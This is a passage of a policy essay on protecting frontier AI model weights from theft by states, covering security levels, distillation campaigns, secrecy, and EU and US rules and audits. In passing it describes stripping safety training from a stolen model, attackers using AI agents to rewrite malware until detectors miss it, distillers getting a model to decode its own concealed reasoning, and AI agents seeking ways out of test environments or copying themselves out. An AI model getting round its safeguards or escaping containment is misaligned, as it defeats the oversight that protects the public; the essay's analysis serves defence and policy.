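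A thief who has a model's weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run it, according to RAND (2024). The architecture is the structure that the weights fit into, and the thief may be able to infer it from the weights. Computing power is more of an obstacle for an amateur than for a state. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) notes that Moonshot, a Chinese company, recommends 64 or more linked accelerators for running Kimi K3, its largest open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download).

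Safeguards trained into a model do little to stop someone who holds its weights. Jeffrey Ladish, who once worked on Anthropic's security team, says in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) that the non-profit he runs, Palisade Research, removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. Anthropic cut off the contractors who gained access to Mythos Preview, but a lab can't do that to someone who has a copy of the model.

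The evidence that states are trying to steal model weights is indirect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Ladish suspects that states have already stolen some, because most of the targets listed in leaked NSA records never appeared in public reports of attacks. That is a reason to doubt that a lack of public reports means no theft has happened, but it is not evidence of any particular theft.

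States have stolen comparable secrets from defenders with strong reasons to protect them. The United States spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property behind its F-35 fighter, but Chinese attackers obtained many of the plans through less secure companies in the project. A frontier lab is exposed in the same way through its cloud providers, chip makers and data-labelling vendors.

The argument based on harm to outsiders is mostly the familiar one that markets give companies too little incentive to prevent harm to others, but sabotage strengthens it. If a foreign state planted a hidden trigger in a model for use in a future war, the company's profits would not suffer in peacetime.

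The four premises support defending some models against states, but not all. RAND limits its analysis to models whose weights are critical to secure, and it describes the assessment of large-scale risks to society as a young field. Whether a given model needs this defense therefore depends largely on how dangerous it is, which the argument doesn't establish.

### What its supporters ask for

RAND makes the most modest recommendation. In 2024 it wrote that if AI improved rapidly, labs would need to invest far more in security than they seemed likely to, starting immediately. It did not claim that any particular lab needed SL5.

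Nevo, that report's first author, goes further in a proposal for the Institute for Progress (IFP). The White House would coordinate two to three years of work by defence, intelligence, energy and science agencies. They would fund research on secure chips and software, develop ways to vet staff, and study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible. The government would then build small prototypes that run finished models, followed by full-scale centres costing tens of billions of dollars. It would own these centres and operate them with private partners, as it does the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

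In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) calls for regulation as well as investment. He would barely regulate low-risk models. Developers of intermediate models would have to evaluate the models' safety and disclose more about them, while the state enforced secrecy around sensitive assets such as the weights. For high-risk models, he wants government-audited data centres, federal clearances for staff, and a classification system that treats the models and the methods of building them as state secrets.

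Arnold compares advanced labs to private nuclear facilities. His account of their weaknesses relies on an April 2025 report by Gladstone AI, which described attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre. Nevo worked on both the RAND and IFP documents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups would be.

### Can anyone keep out a determined state?

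Some of RAND's experts thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state, and the record of governments supports them. Ladish points out that attackers have breached even the NSA and the FBI. Chinese attackers took 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, which held security clearance forms listing applicants' debts, relationships and foreign contacts. Companies seem unlikely to do better, since they can't arrest spies or read their messages.

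An unreachable standard could also create false confidence. A lab might find an isolated network too inconvenient, adopt something weaker, and tell its board that the two were equivalent. It might then train a model it would otherwise have considered too dangerous to hold.

Protection can be worth paying for even if it isn't certain to work. Ladish thinks advanced states can compromise almost any target, but that doing so is expensive. A zero-day can cost millions of dollars to develop, and each use risks exposing it, so even a rich intelligence service has to choose its targets. If a lab moved from SL3 to SL4, a leading state would have to use one of its few top-priority operations against it instead of a routine one.

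If better protection cut the annual chance of theft from 60% to 20%, the chance that the weights were still safe after three years would rise from about 6% to 51%. Nobody knows the true figures, but the example shows that a lab could gain a lot from defences that still fail quite often.

Delaying a theft also helps, because models become outdated quickly. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a scheme for moving from SL3 to SL4 that aims to lengthen a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years. A thief who needs a year to copy a model ends up with a year-old model, which by then may be no better than one anyone can download.

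Attackers' tools are also getting cheaper, so a defence that depends on raising attackers' costs will weaken unless the lab keeps improving it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group, apparently working for Russian intelligence, that used the company's Claude models to monitor the group's malware. When security software recognised a program, AI agents rewrote it until the software no longer detected it. Identifying an attacker's tools used to gain defenders time because the attacker had to replace them, but this group had automated much of that work.

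A lab would also struggle to find out whether its defences were good enough. Ladish argues that states have far better attackers than the companies labs hire to test them, and can do things those companies legally can't, such as placing spies on a lab's staff. IFP proposes that the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with zero-days, physical intrusion and insiders' passwords.

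The objection is a good reason to distrust any promise that a lab is safe from states, but not a good reason to stop at SL3, where a state could succeed with a routine operation.

### Slower research

Strong protection takes research time as well as money. Rosen, the former White House official who judged the labs to be below SL3, said that isolating systems, tightening supply chains and limiting employees' access could slow the development of AI models, according to Gupta. RAND says that SL4 requires labs to sacrifice significantly more productivity and convenience than the levels below it. Its experts argued most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would disrupt collaboration and a lab's culture.

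Public estimates of cost and time are rough. In a February 2024 talk, Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, but warned that the estimate was not well calibrated. He also said that some of the necessary research might take as long as five years, a figure he attributed to RAND but could not confirm. Five years from that talk would be early 2029, close to the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029. IFP's figures are not directly comparable with Ladish's, because its two to three years refers to a coordinated government effort and its tens of billions of dollars would pay for data centres.

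If the estimate of a third of the budget is roughly right, a lab that paid for SL5 itself would have only two thirds as much to spend on everything else as an equally rich rival that didn't. The rival would probably overtake it, and the company with the weaker defences would then have the most capable model. IFP calls this a race to the bottom and gives it as one of two reasons why the market won't solve the problem.

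This argues more against one lab acting alone than against protection. If the government imposed the same requirements on every American lab, or paid for the work, none would fall behind another as a result. Arnold recommends presenting the spending as joint government investment rather than a regulatory burden.

American labs could still lose ground to Chinese labs that spent less on security. But the American lead is worth less if China can copy the leading model, so it may be reasonable to accept some loss of speed to protect that model.

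Better engineering could reduce how much security slows researchers down. The copy-resistant interfaces that RAND recommends would let more of them keep working normally without full access to the weights. Developing these tools in advance need not slow anyone, since a lab can wait to deploy them until it has a model that needs them.

### Copying a model without stealing it

A rival that can get most of a model's capability another way has less reason to steal the weights. One such way is distillation, which means training its own model on a better model's answers. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted further distillation campaigns by seven China-based labs since its first disclosure in February. For five of the labs, it published the number of exchanges with Claude it had observed.

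| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

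The counts total about 190 million exchanges, and most cover only a few weeks. The other two companies worked less directly. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax used a shell company to sell access to American models, apparently to collect its customers' conversations.

The companies wanted Claude's reasoning more than its answers. Alibaba added an instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning first. At the campaign's peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot and DeepSeek got around one of Anthropic's protections, which replaced Claude's full reasoning with a coded reference. They pasted the reference into a new session and got Claude to turn it back into text.

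Anthropic made the attributions itself, and it competes with the companies it accuses. But the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued a similar warning the same month about six China-based firms, and their warning also covered models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

A rival can also wait. China's best models score about as well on dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, and most Chinese companies release the weights of their best models. A state that stole nothing could therefore expect to download a comparable model in roughly half a year. For models that are already on sale, the advantage seems to be closer to six months than to the years that *AI Security Priorities* warns theft could erase.

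These figures weaken the case for protecting a publicly available model against states. Anyone can buy its answers, and its capabilities will probably be free within the year.

The case for defending a model against states is much stronger when the lab keeps it to itself, because rivals can't get its answers to distil. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which is open to the general public. The SL5 draft is mainly for labs that use their best model internally. Tests of released models can't measure how far ahead those internal models are, so the real gap may be wider than six and a half months.

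Even if a model is already on sale, stealing it would give an attacker a complete copy immediately, whereas distilling it gives an imitation of uncertain quality. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* says that nobody knows how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation rather than its developers' ingenuity. Getting a copy months earlier could matter a great deal if the model is good at finding zero-days, because software companies need that time to fix the flaws it finds.

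A thief would also not need the chips to train a model. Transformer reports that DeepSeek's chief executive told investors, in leaked remarks, that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. If Moonshot's recommendation for Kimi K3 is any guide, a thief could run one copy of a stolen model on a few dozen accelerators. Large-scale use would take far more. OpenAI planned to give its automated research "intern" about eight times as much effective computing power as DeepSeek had in total. A company in DeepSeek's position could use a stolen model for a cyberattack, but it could not match OpenAI's pace of automated research.

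A thief can remove the safeguards from a stolen model, and Anthropic found that safeguards do not carry over to a distilled copy either. In its research, distilled models could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the exchanges harvested to train them contained little on those subjects. A lab that guards its weights but leaves distillation unchecked therefore protects the public from only part of the danger.

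### Secrecy and concentrated power

Tight security leaves fewer people able to notice wrongdoing. All of Anthropic's full-time employees can read its security roadmap. If the company divided information as strictly as RAND's highest security level for algorithmic insights requires, few of them would know enough to contradict a false claim about a model's safety.

Government help could also lead to government control. Ladish believes that labs won't reach SL5 without heavy state involvement, and he mentions partial nationalisation as a possibility, but he is also "quite worried" about a government having a monopoly over one of the most powerful technologies ever made. He argues that fewer AI projects would be easier to defend, which puts security in direct conflict with spreading power.

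RAND's levels give little protection against a lab's own government. In most of its analysis of state attackers, RAND assumes that a foreign country is trying to copy the weights in secret. It warns that weights would be significantly harder to secure in a country whose intelligence services have a history of using state power against domestic targets.

Arnold, who has written extensively about the harm of excessive government secrecy, takes the problem seriously but still concludes that disclosure rules cannot keep spies out. But a lab can hide its weights, algorithms and security settings without hiding what its models can do or what has gone wrong with them. Independent evaluators can also work inside a secure facility. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called in December 2026 for evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI,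 Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Each evaluator would need vetting and could become an insider threat, though a few evaluators would add little to the risk from a lab's own staff.

This reply works better for RAND's benchmarks than for Arnold's proposal. If the government classified high-risk models and the methods of building them, evaluators might need its permission to publish their findings, including those about how the government used the models. Ladish wants systems to hold the government accountable, but he doesn't describe any. Until someone does, the objection is a strong reason to limit secrecy to information that would help a thief.

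### Protection that rises with capability

A lab doesn't have to protect every model against states from the first day of training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that security rules could get stricter as AI systems become more capable. Companies might then turn to their country's intelligence and security agencies for help, especially at the high end of SL4 and SL5. Most experts in the 2023 survey similarly supported making security proportional to a model's capabilities.

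Anthropic's earlier policy also followed this principle. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage in which the company expected to need a standard that could stop theft by states, "especially in the case of dramatic acceleration". Anthropic has since replaced that policy with one in which it commits to less.

A lab can train a much better model in less time than it takes to build a secure data centre. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, securing hardware supply chains and facilities would take years. A lab that waits until a model is dangerous to start this work will therefore finish too late.

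RAND advises labs that need to climb several levels quickly to start the slow measures from the higher levels before they finish the lower ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise advise labs that may one day need to protect their insights against states to start early on facilities, vetting and supplier checks. The SL5 draft covers only such slow measures. IFP calls the aim "optionality", the ability to raise security quickly without using every tool immediately. Its prototype data centres could be used in an emergency to secure models that are found to be dangerous only after training.

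Some security work is useful no matter how the argument about SL5 ends. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that labs need modern, well-run security foundations and that confidential computing is a strategic next step for protecting weights.

Waiting is also risky because a state could place an employee or alter a server's firmware while a lab is still at SL3, and keep that access after the lab has built stronger defences. Vetting and hardware checks therefore belong among the early measures. Somebody also has to decide when a model has become dangerous enough to need more protection, and a lab that would have to pay for it has a reason to decide late.

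On present evidence, labs should go beyond SL3 for powerful models they don't release, and should start the slow work needed for SL5. The case for imposing SL5 on every frontier lab now is weaker, and it depends on facts that nobody has measured well, including how far ahead the labs' best models really are, how much strict security slows research, and how much it reduces the chance of theft.

Suppose a lab leads the best open-weight model by six and a half months, strict security slows its research by 10%, and a theft would wipe out the whole lead. The lab would lose 1.2 months of progress a year to the slowdown. Counting only the lead, the security would be worthwhile if it cut the annual chance of theft by more than about 18 percentage points. If it slowed research by only 2%, a cut of about 4 points would be enough. Both thresholds would be lower if the theft also harmed outsiders, and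 higher if the thief were short of chips.

Anthropic could help establish how large the slowdown is by publishing the measurements from its isolated-network prototype. The chance of theft is harder to estimate, because spies don't disclose their successful thefts. The exercises IFP proposes could provide some evidence if the same government team attacked a lab at SL3 and again after it reached SL4, and recorded how long each attempt took.

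## What does the law require, and who checks?

None of the main AI laws in the European Union and the United States requires a frontier lab to be able to keep out a nation-state attacker. The EU asks labs to decide which attackers they will defend against and lists controls they should have. California, New York and Illinois require large labs to publish how they protect their model weights and to follow what they publish. The US federal government has no general security rule for labs, but it can set conditions for labs that sell to it.

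### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as a possible source of large-scale harm ("systemic risk"), must give the models and their physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), published in final form on 10 July 2025, gives the details. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool for showing compliance. A lab that doesn't sign the Code must still comply with the Act, and signing doesn't conclusively prove compliance.

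Each signatory defines a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its protections are meant to stop. The goal must cover "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". This is more than ISO/IEC 27001 requires, since a signatory can't leave out criminals or its own staff. States are covered only as "other expected threat actors", but a lab that hires former intelligence officers to watch for spies would find it hard to claim that it doesn't expect state attackers. The Code makes no exception for insiders with access to the weights, whom Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes. However, it doesn't specify how skilled or well funded any of these attackers are, so two labs can write the same goal and prepare for very different attacks.

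An appendix to the Code lists the controls. Several resemble RAND's benchmarks:

- a register of every device and location that holds weights
- encryption of stored weights, with the keys in dedicated hardware
- limits on the output of any interface that can reach the weights
- a review at least every six months of who and what may use those interfaces
- background checks on employees and contractors who might get access
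- isolation of models that might try to copy themselves out
- checks of training data for tampering

A lab may replace a listed measure if the alternative achieves the same objective and the lab justifies the change. It may also introduce the controls in stages as its models become more capable.

Under the Code, a lab has to report how far its protections align with "relevant international standards or other relevant guidance". The Code gives RAND's 2024 report as an example of such guidance but doesn't use RAND's security levels. A recital adds that international standards may help a signatory show compliance where they cover the same matters as the chapter. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate could therefore support a lab's case on background checks or access management, but it would not show that the lab keeps a register of its weights, because Annex A doesn't require one.

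The AI Office, part of the European Commission, checks compliance. Each signatory sends it their framework and, before or around each model's release, a report on that model. Neither is redacted unless national security law requires it. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code calls for independent security reviews only if the lab's own expertise is inadequate. It also calls for frequent red-teaming, but only "as appropriate", in which skilled testers, who may be the lab's own employees, try to break in.

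Signatories have to protect a model throughout its life, but they have to report on it to the AI Office only when they place it on the market. A lab that keeps its best model for internal research may therefore never have to report on it, although such models have the strongest case for protection against states. The Code also exempts labs from protecting any model less capable than one whose weights are free to download. If open models continue to trail closed ones by about half a year, the duty to protect a model may end within a year of its release.

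CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may shape expectations in other countries.

### Three state laws on unreleased weights

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share much of their wording. Their main duties apply to a developer that has trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the California law, lists ten subjects the framework must cover.

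Two of the ten requirements concern security standards. The lab has to describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", and its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The second covers both sabotage and theft, whether by insiders or outsiders. Weights that customers can use only through a paid service presumably count as unreleased, since the lab hasn't published them.

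The laws don't name a standard. A lab could cite ISO/IEC 27001, the CSF or RAND's SL3 standard, or say it has taken a little from each. New York requires somewhat more. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a lab's framework must describe "in detail" how the lab "handles" each subject, while California and Illinois require it to describe how the lab "approaches" each one.

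| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
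| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |

New York's governor signed the final amendments to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The dates and penalties for Illinois are in the Illinois Act and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

These laws turn a lab's own promises into legal duties. New York's attorney general can sue a large lab that fails to follow its own framework, and all three laws forbid materially false statements about compliance. But it is hard to show that a lab has broken a promise to take "appropriate measures", so the laws also encourage vague wording. A lab may redact its published framework to protect its cybersecurity, which is reasonable but makes vague commitments harder to spot.

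The revenue threshold is a poor way to decide which developers need strong security. A well-funded company with few customers could train a model that a state would want to steal, yet have only the lighter duties that apply to smaller developers.

Labs also have little duty to report a theft. In all three laws, unauthorised access to weights or their exfiltration counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Under that definition, a lab would not have to tell anyone if a foreign intelligence service copied its model and used it quietly. Lawmakers also weakened SB 53 before passing it. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, they narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that the main duties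 cover.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first US state to require an outside check. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large lab to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the lab may not tie payment to the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the lab may forbid copying and require that the documents stay on its premises. The auditor reports whether the lab has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and assesses the lab's internal controls. The lab has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

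The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a move from requiring companies to document their risk management to requiring them to show that it works as intended. That is an important change, but the auditor still compares the lab with a framework the lab wrote, much as an ISO/IEC 27001 auditor does. If the framework doesn't mention state attackers, the Act gives the auditor no basis for reporting that a state could steal the weights.

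The Act calls for auditors with access to experts in "the safety of frontier models", which is different expertise from breaking into computer networks. It doesn't require a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in). Illinois officials can ask for the report but may receive it with redactions, so the auditor, whom the lab pays, could be the only outsider to see the full findings. The AI Office in Brussels is better placed to see full findings, although nobody has to audit the reports it receives.

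Other governments have considered audits. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York's lawmakers dropped an audit requirement from earlier drafts. Virginia has ordered a study of independent verification organisations (DLA Piper, 2026). A bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act", would have the federal government license and oversee such organisations. Licensing would address one weakness of the Illinois law, which lets labs choose any competent auditor. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois would also have to let labs follow federal rules instead of its own if the federal rules were at least as strict.

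### Federal measures

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. One of its stated aims is to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", but it does not specify a security standard for labs, either a general one or a stricter one. Most of its security measures are for government systems and critical infrastructure.

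The order's provisions on frontier models concern what the models can do to other people's systems. The order gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in these provisions authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

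The NSA's decision could still be useful for security. The Code of Practice and the state laws leave each lab to judge when a model is dangerous enough to need more protection. Under the order, an outside body with access to secret intelligence makes a similar judgement. The designation does not currently require the lab to guard the weights, but a future law could require SL4 protection for any model the NSA designates.

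Congress has gone further for companies that sell AI to the military. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, directs the Defense Department to develop a framework of cyber and physical security requirements for the AI it acquires, which it can then write into its contracts. Section 1513 doesn't itself set a security level or apply to labs that do no defence work.

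### What other industries needed

Mitch and colleagues also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity in early 2025 for their study of American security regimes. They count seven regimes in the text but list eight in the table.

| Regime | What it protects | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards | High-risk chemical plants | Government |
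| NERC Critical Infrastructure Protection | The bulk electricity system | Industry and government |
| Nuclear reactor regulation | Nuclear power plants | Government |
| National Industrial Security Program | Classified information held by contractors | Government |
| Defence contract clause 252.204-7012 | Sensitive defence information held by contractors | Government |
| FedRAMP | Cloud services that federal agencies use | Government |
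| HIPAA | Health information | Government |
| PCI Data Security Standard | Payment card data | Industry |

The researchers concluded that a regime needs security requirements, a way to verify compliance, a way to enforce it, and an organisation with the authority, money and expertise to run the regime. Where any of these was weak, fewer companies complied and gaps in security were more common. The researchers also recommend that a regime match its requirements to each company's risk and capacity, and consult those it affects. They don't present the eight regimes as models to copy, because political compromise shaped many of their features.

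Of these four elements, the general standards provide requirements, and ISO/IEC 27001 also provides some verification. Neither standard gives anyone authority over a lab that chooses not to use it.

### How SP 800-171 became compulsory

The defence contract clause shows what it takes to get a general standard enforced. NIST published SP 800-171 in 2015 to protect sensitive but unclassified government information on contractors' systems. It drew most of the requirements from the moderate baseline of SP 800-53. Publication alone did not require anyone to follow them.

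The Defense Department then made SP 800-171 a condition of its contracts. Clause 252.204-7012 required contractors that held such information to implement SP 800-171 by the end of 2017, report cyber incidents within 72 hours, and pass the same terms on to subcontractors that handled the information. The regime now had an authority, a set of requirements and a penalty, since a contractor could lose its contract. But it had almost no verification, because contractors assessed themselves.

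In 2019 the US Defense Department's inspector general reported that the contractors it had examined did not consistently apply the required controls. The department began collecting contractors' self-assessed scores in 2020. It then built a certification scheme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), and began writing it into contracts in November 2025.

CMMC has three levels. The first covers basic precautions, which contractors assess themselves. The second covers the 110 requirements of SP 800-171, and for many contracts an accredited outside assessor must check them every three years. The third adds 24 requirements from SP 800-172, which NIST wrote to counter sophisticated, well-resourced attackers. Government assessors check this level. A senior official at each company must affirm every year that it still complies, and a false claim can lead to a fraud case.

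The department scheduled outside certification to become a routine requirement in November 2026, more than eleven years after NIST published SP 800-171. If RAND's SL3 standard took as long to become an audited requirement, labs would not have to prove they met it until late 2037. A frontier regime could move faster because it would cover a handful of companies rather than the department's tens of thousands of suppliers. Congress also told the department to build its section 1513 framework on existing schemes such as CMMC where it can, so the department would not have to start from scratch.

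### Four options for AI

Mitch and colleagues set out four ways to strengthen security at AI companies and rate what each would achieve.

| Approach | Who would be covered | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | Every developer of high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Authorisation to sell to federal agencies | Developers that want federal business | Medium | Medium | Medium |
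| Certification by an industry body | Developers that volunteer | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation with government | Developers that volunteer | Low | Low | Low |

In the first approach, Congress would create a regulator within the Department of Commerce. Developers would register their models, submit security plans and accept inspections. The regulator could fine them, publish their failures or suspend their operations. The researchers include the goal of protecting models against nation-states only in this approach.

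The second option would extend FedRAMP to AI developers, with stricter requirements for more sensitive government uses. The third resembles the payment card industry's scheme, in which companies agree to binding rules and can lose their certificates. The fourth would give labs threat intelligence, access to government penetration testers and help with vetting staff, without imposing a standard.

The researchers advise governments to choose among the four options according to how much harm they think frontier models could do and how far they trust market incentives. The ratings are predictions, since nobody has tried any of these schemes on frontier labs, but each option's design determines which labs it covers. The second can't protect the public from the theft of a model whose developer doesn't want federal customers, however strict its rules are. If the purpose is to stop states from stealing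 the most dangerous models, only the first option covers every lab that has one.

### Audits and break-in attempts

A regime meant to stop a particular attacker needs a way to check whether a lab can stop that attacker. An auditor and a team of testers produce different evidence about this.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a capable state could steal a lab's weights. If the lab passes an audit that 95% of well-defended labs and 90% of vulnerable ones would pass, the official should lower the estimate only to about 49%. If the lab instead withstands a team of testers who would break into 60% of vulnerable labs, the estimate should fall to about 29%. If the testers would break into only 20% of vulnerable labs, it should fall to about 44%. These percentages are invented, but they show why the testers' skill matters so much. When a team far weaker than an intelligence service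 fails to break in, that is only weak evidence that the service would fail too.

A successful break-in is much stronger evidence than a failed one, because it shows that at least one route to the weights exists, and the lab can close it. An audit is rarely as conclusive, because a missing signature or an outdated access list may or may not help a thief.

But testers examine only the routes they try, over a few weeks, under rules that the lab has agreed to. For threats that hired testers can't legally imitate, such as bribery, the best evidence may come from an auditor who reviews how the lab vets and monitors its staff. An auditor can also check that the lab keeps a complete register of its weights. Testers might find one forgotten copy, but that wouldn't show whether the register included all the others. Audits and tests both fail if the scope is wrong. Anthropic had left its human-feedback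 platforms out of its risk assessment, so auditors and testers working from that assessment would have had no reason to look at them.

Established regimes combine the two methods. The payment card standard requires a penetration test at least once a year, and the highest level of CMMC also requires penetration testing. The strictest of Mitch and colleagues' four options combines audits, inspections, whistleblower protection and tests by independent government teams. Illinois therefore requires less evidence about a frontier lab's defences than the payment card industry requires from many businesses that handle card numbers.

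Government testers, such as those IFP proposes, could imitate a state attacker most closely. They would also learn how to steal the lab's weights, so they would need close supervision, and their full reports would be almost as sensitive as the weights.

### Checklists that age and promises that change

One objection to putting a security standard into law is that companies will do only what it requires. The standard will also become outdated, because agencies revise rules more slowly than labs change their computer systems. A rule written in 2023 would probably not have covered AI agents that look for ways out of their test environments.

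SP 800-171 illustrates the problem. NIST issued a new revision in May 2024, but the Defense Department told contractors to keep following the 2020 version. This was sensible because contractors and assessors had spent years preparing for the old requirements. But a fixed standard becomes harder to change as companies put more effort into meeting it.

The alternative is to rely on labs to update their own protections, which they can weaken as quickly as they strengthen. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its conditional commitments with a policy that binds it to less. The three state laws would not prevent this. They make it punishable for a large lab to break the commitments in its framework, but the lab can still change the framework. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and from then on it has to comply only with the new version.

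Laws can lapse too. Congress let the legal authority for the chemical security regime in RAND's study expire in July 2023. But a lab can't end a legal requirement by itself, even in a close race, when it would be most tempted to.

Regulators can also write rules that go out of date more slowly. The EU Code states an objective for each control, such as preventing unauthorised copying of weights, and lets a lab meet it with a newer method. Mitch and colleagues suggest combining specific measures, required outcomes and risk assessment for the government-enforced option. A law could set the class of attacker that a lab must withstand and the tests it must pass, and leave the list of controls to a technical body that revises it every year. The attacker classes would need revision less often than a list of settings for this year's chips, but they would still need it because AI tools are making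 weaker attackers more capable.
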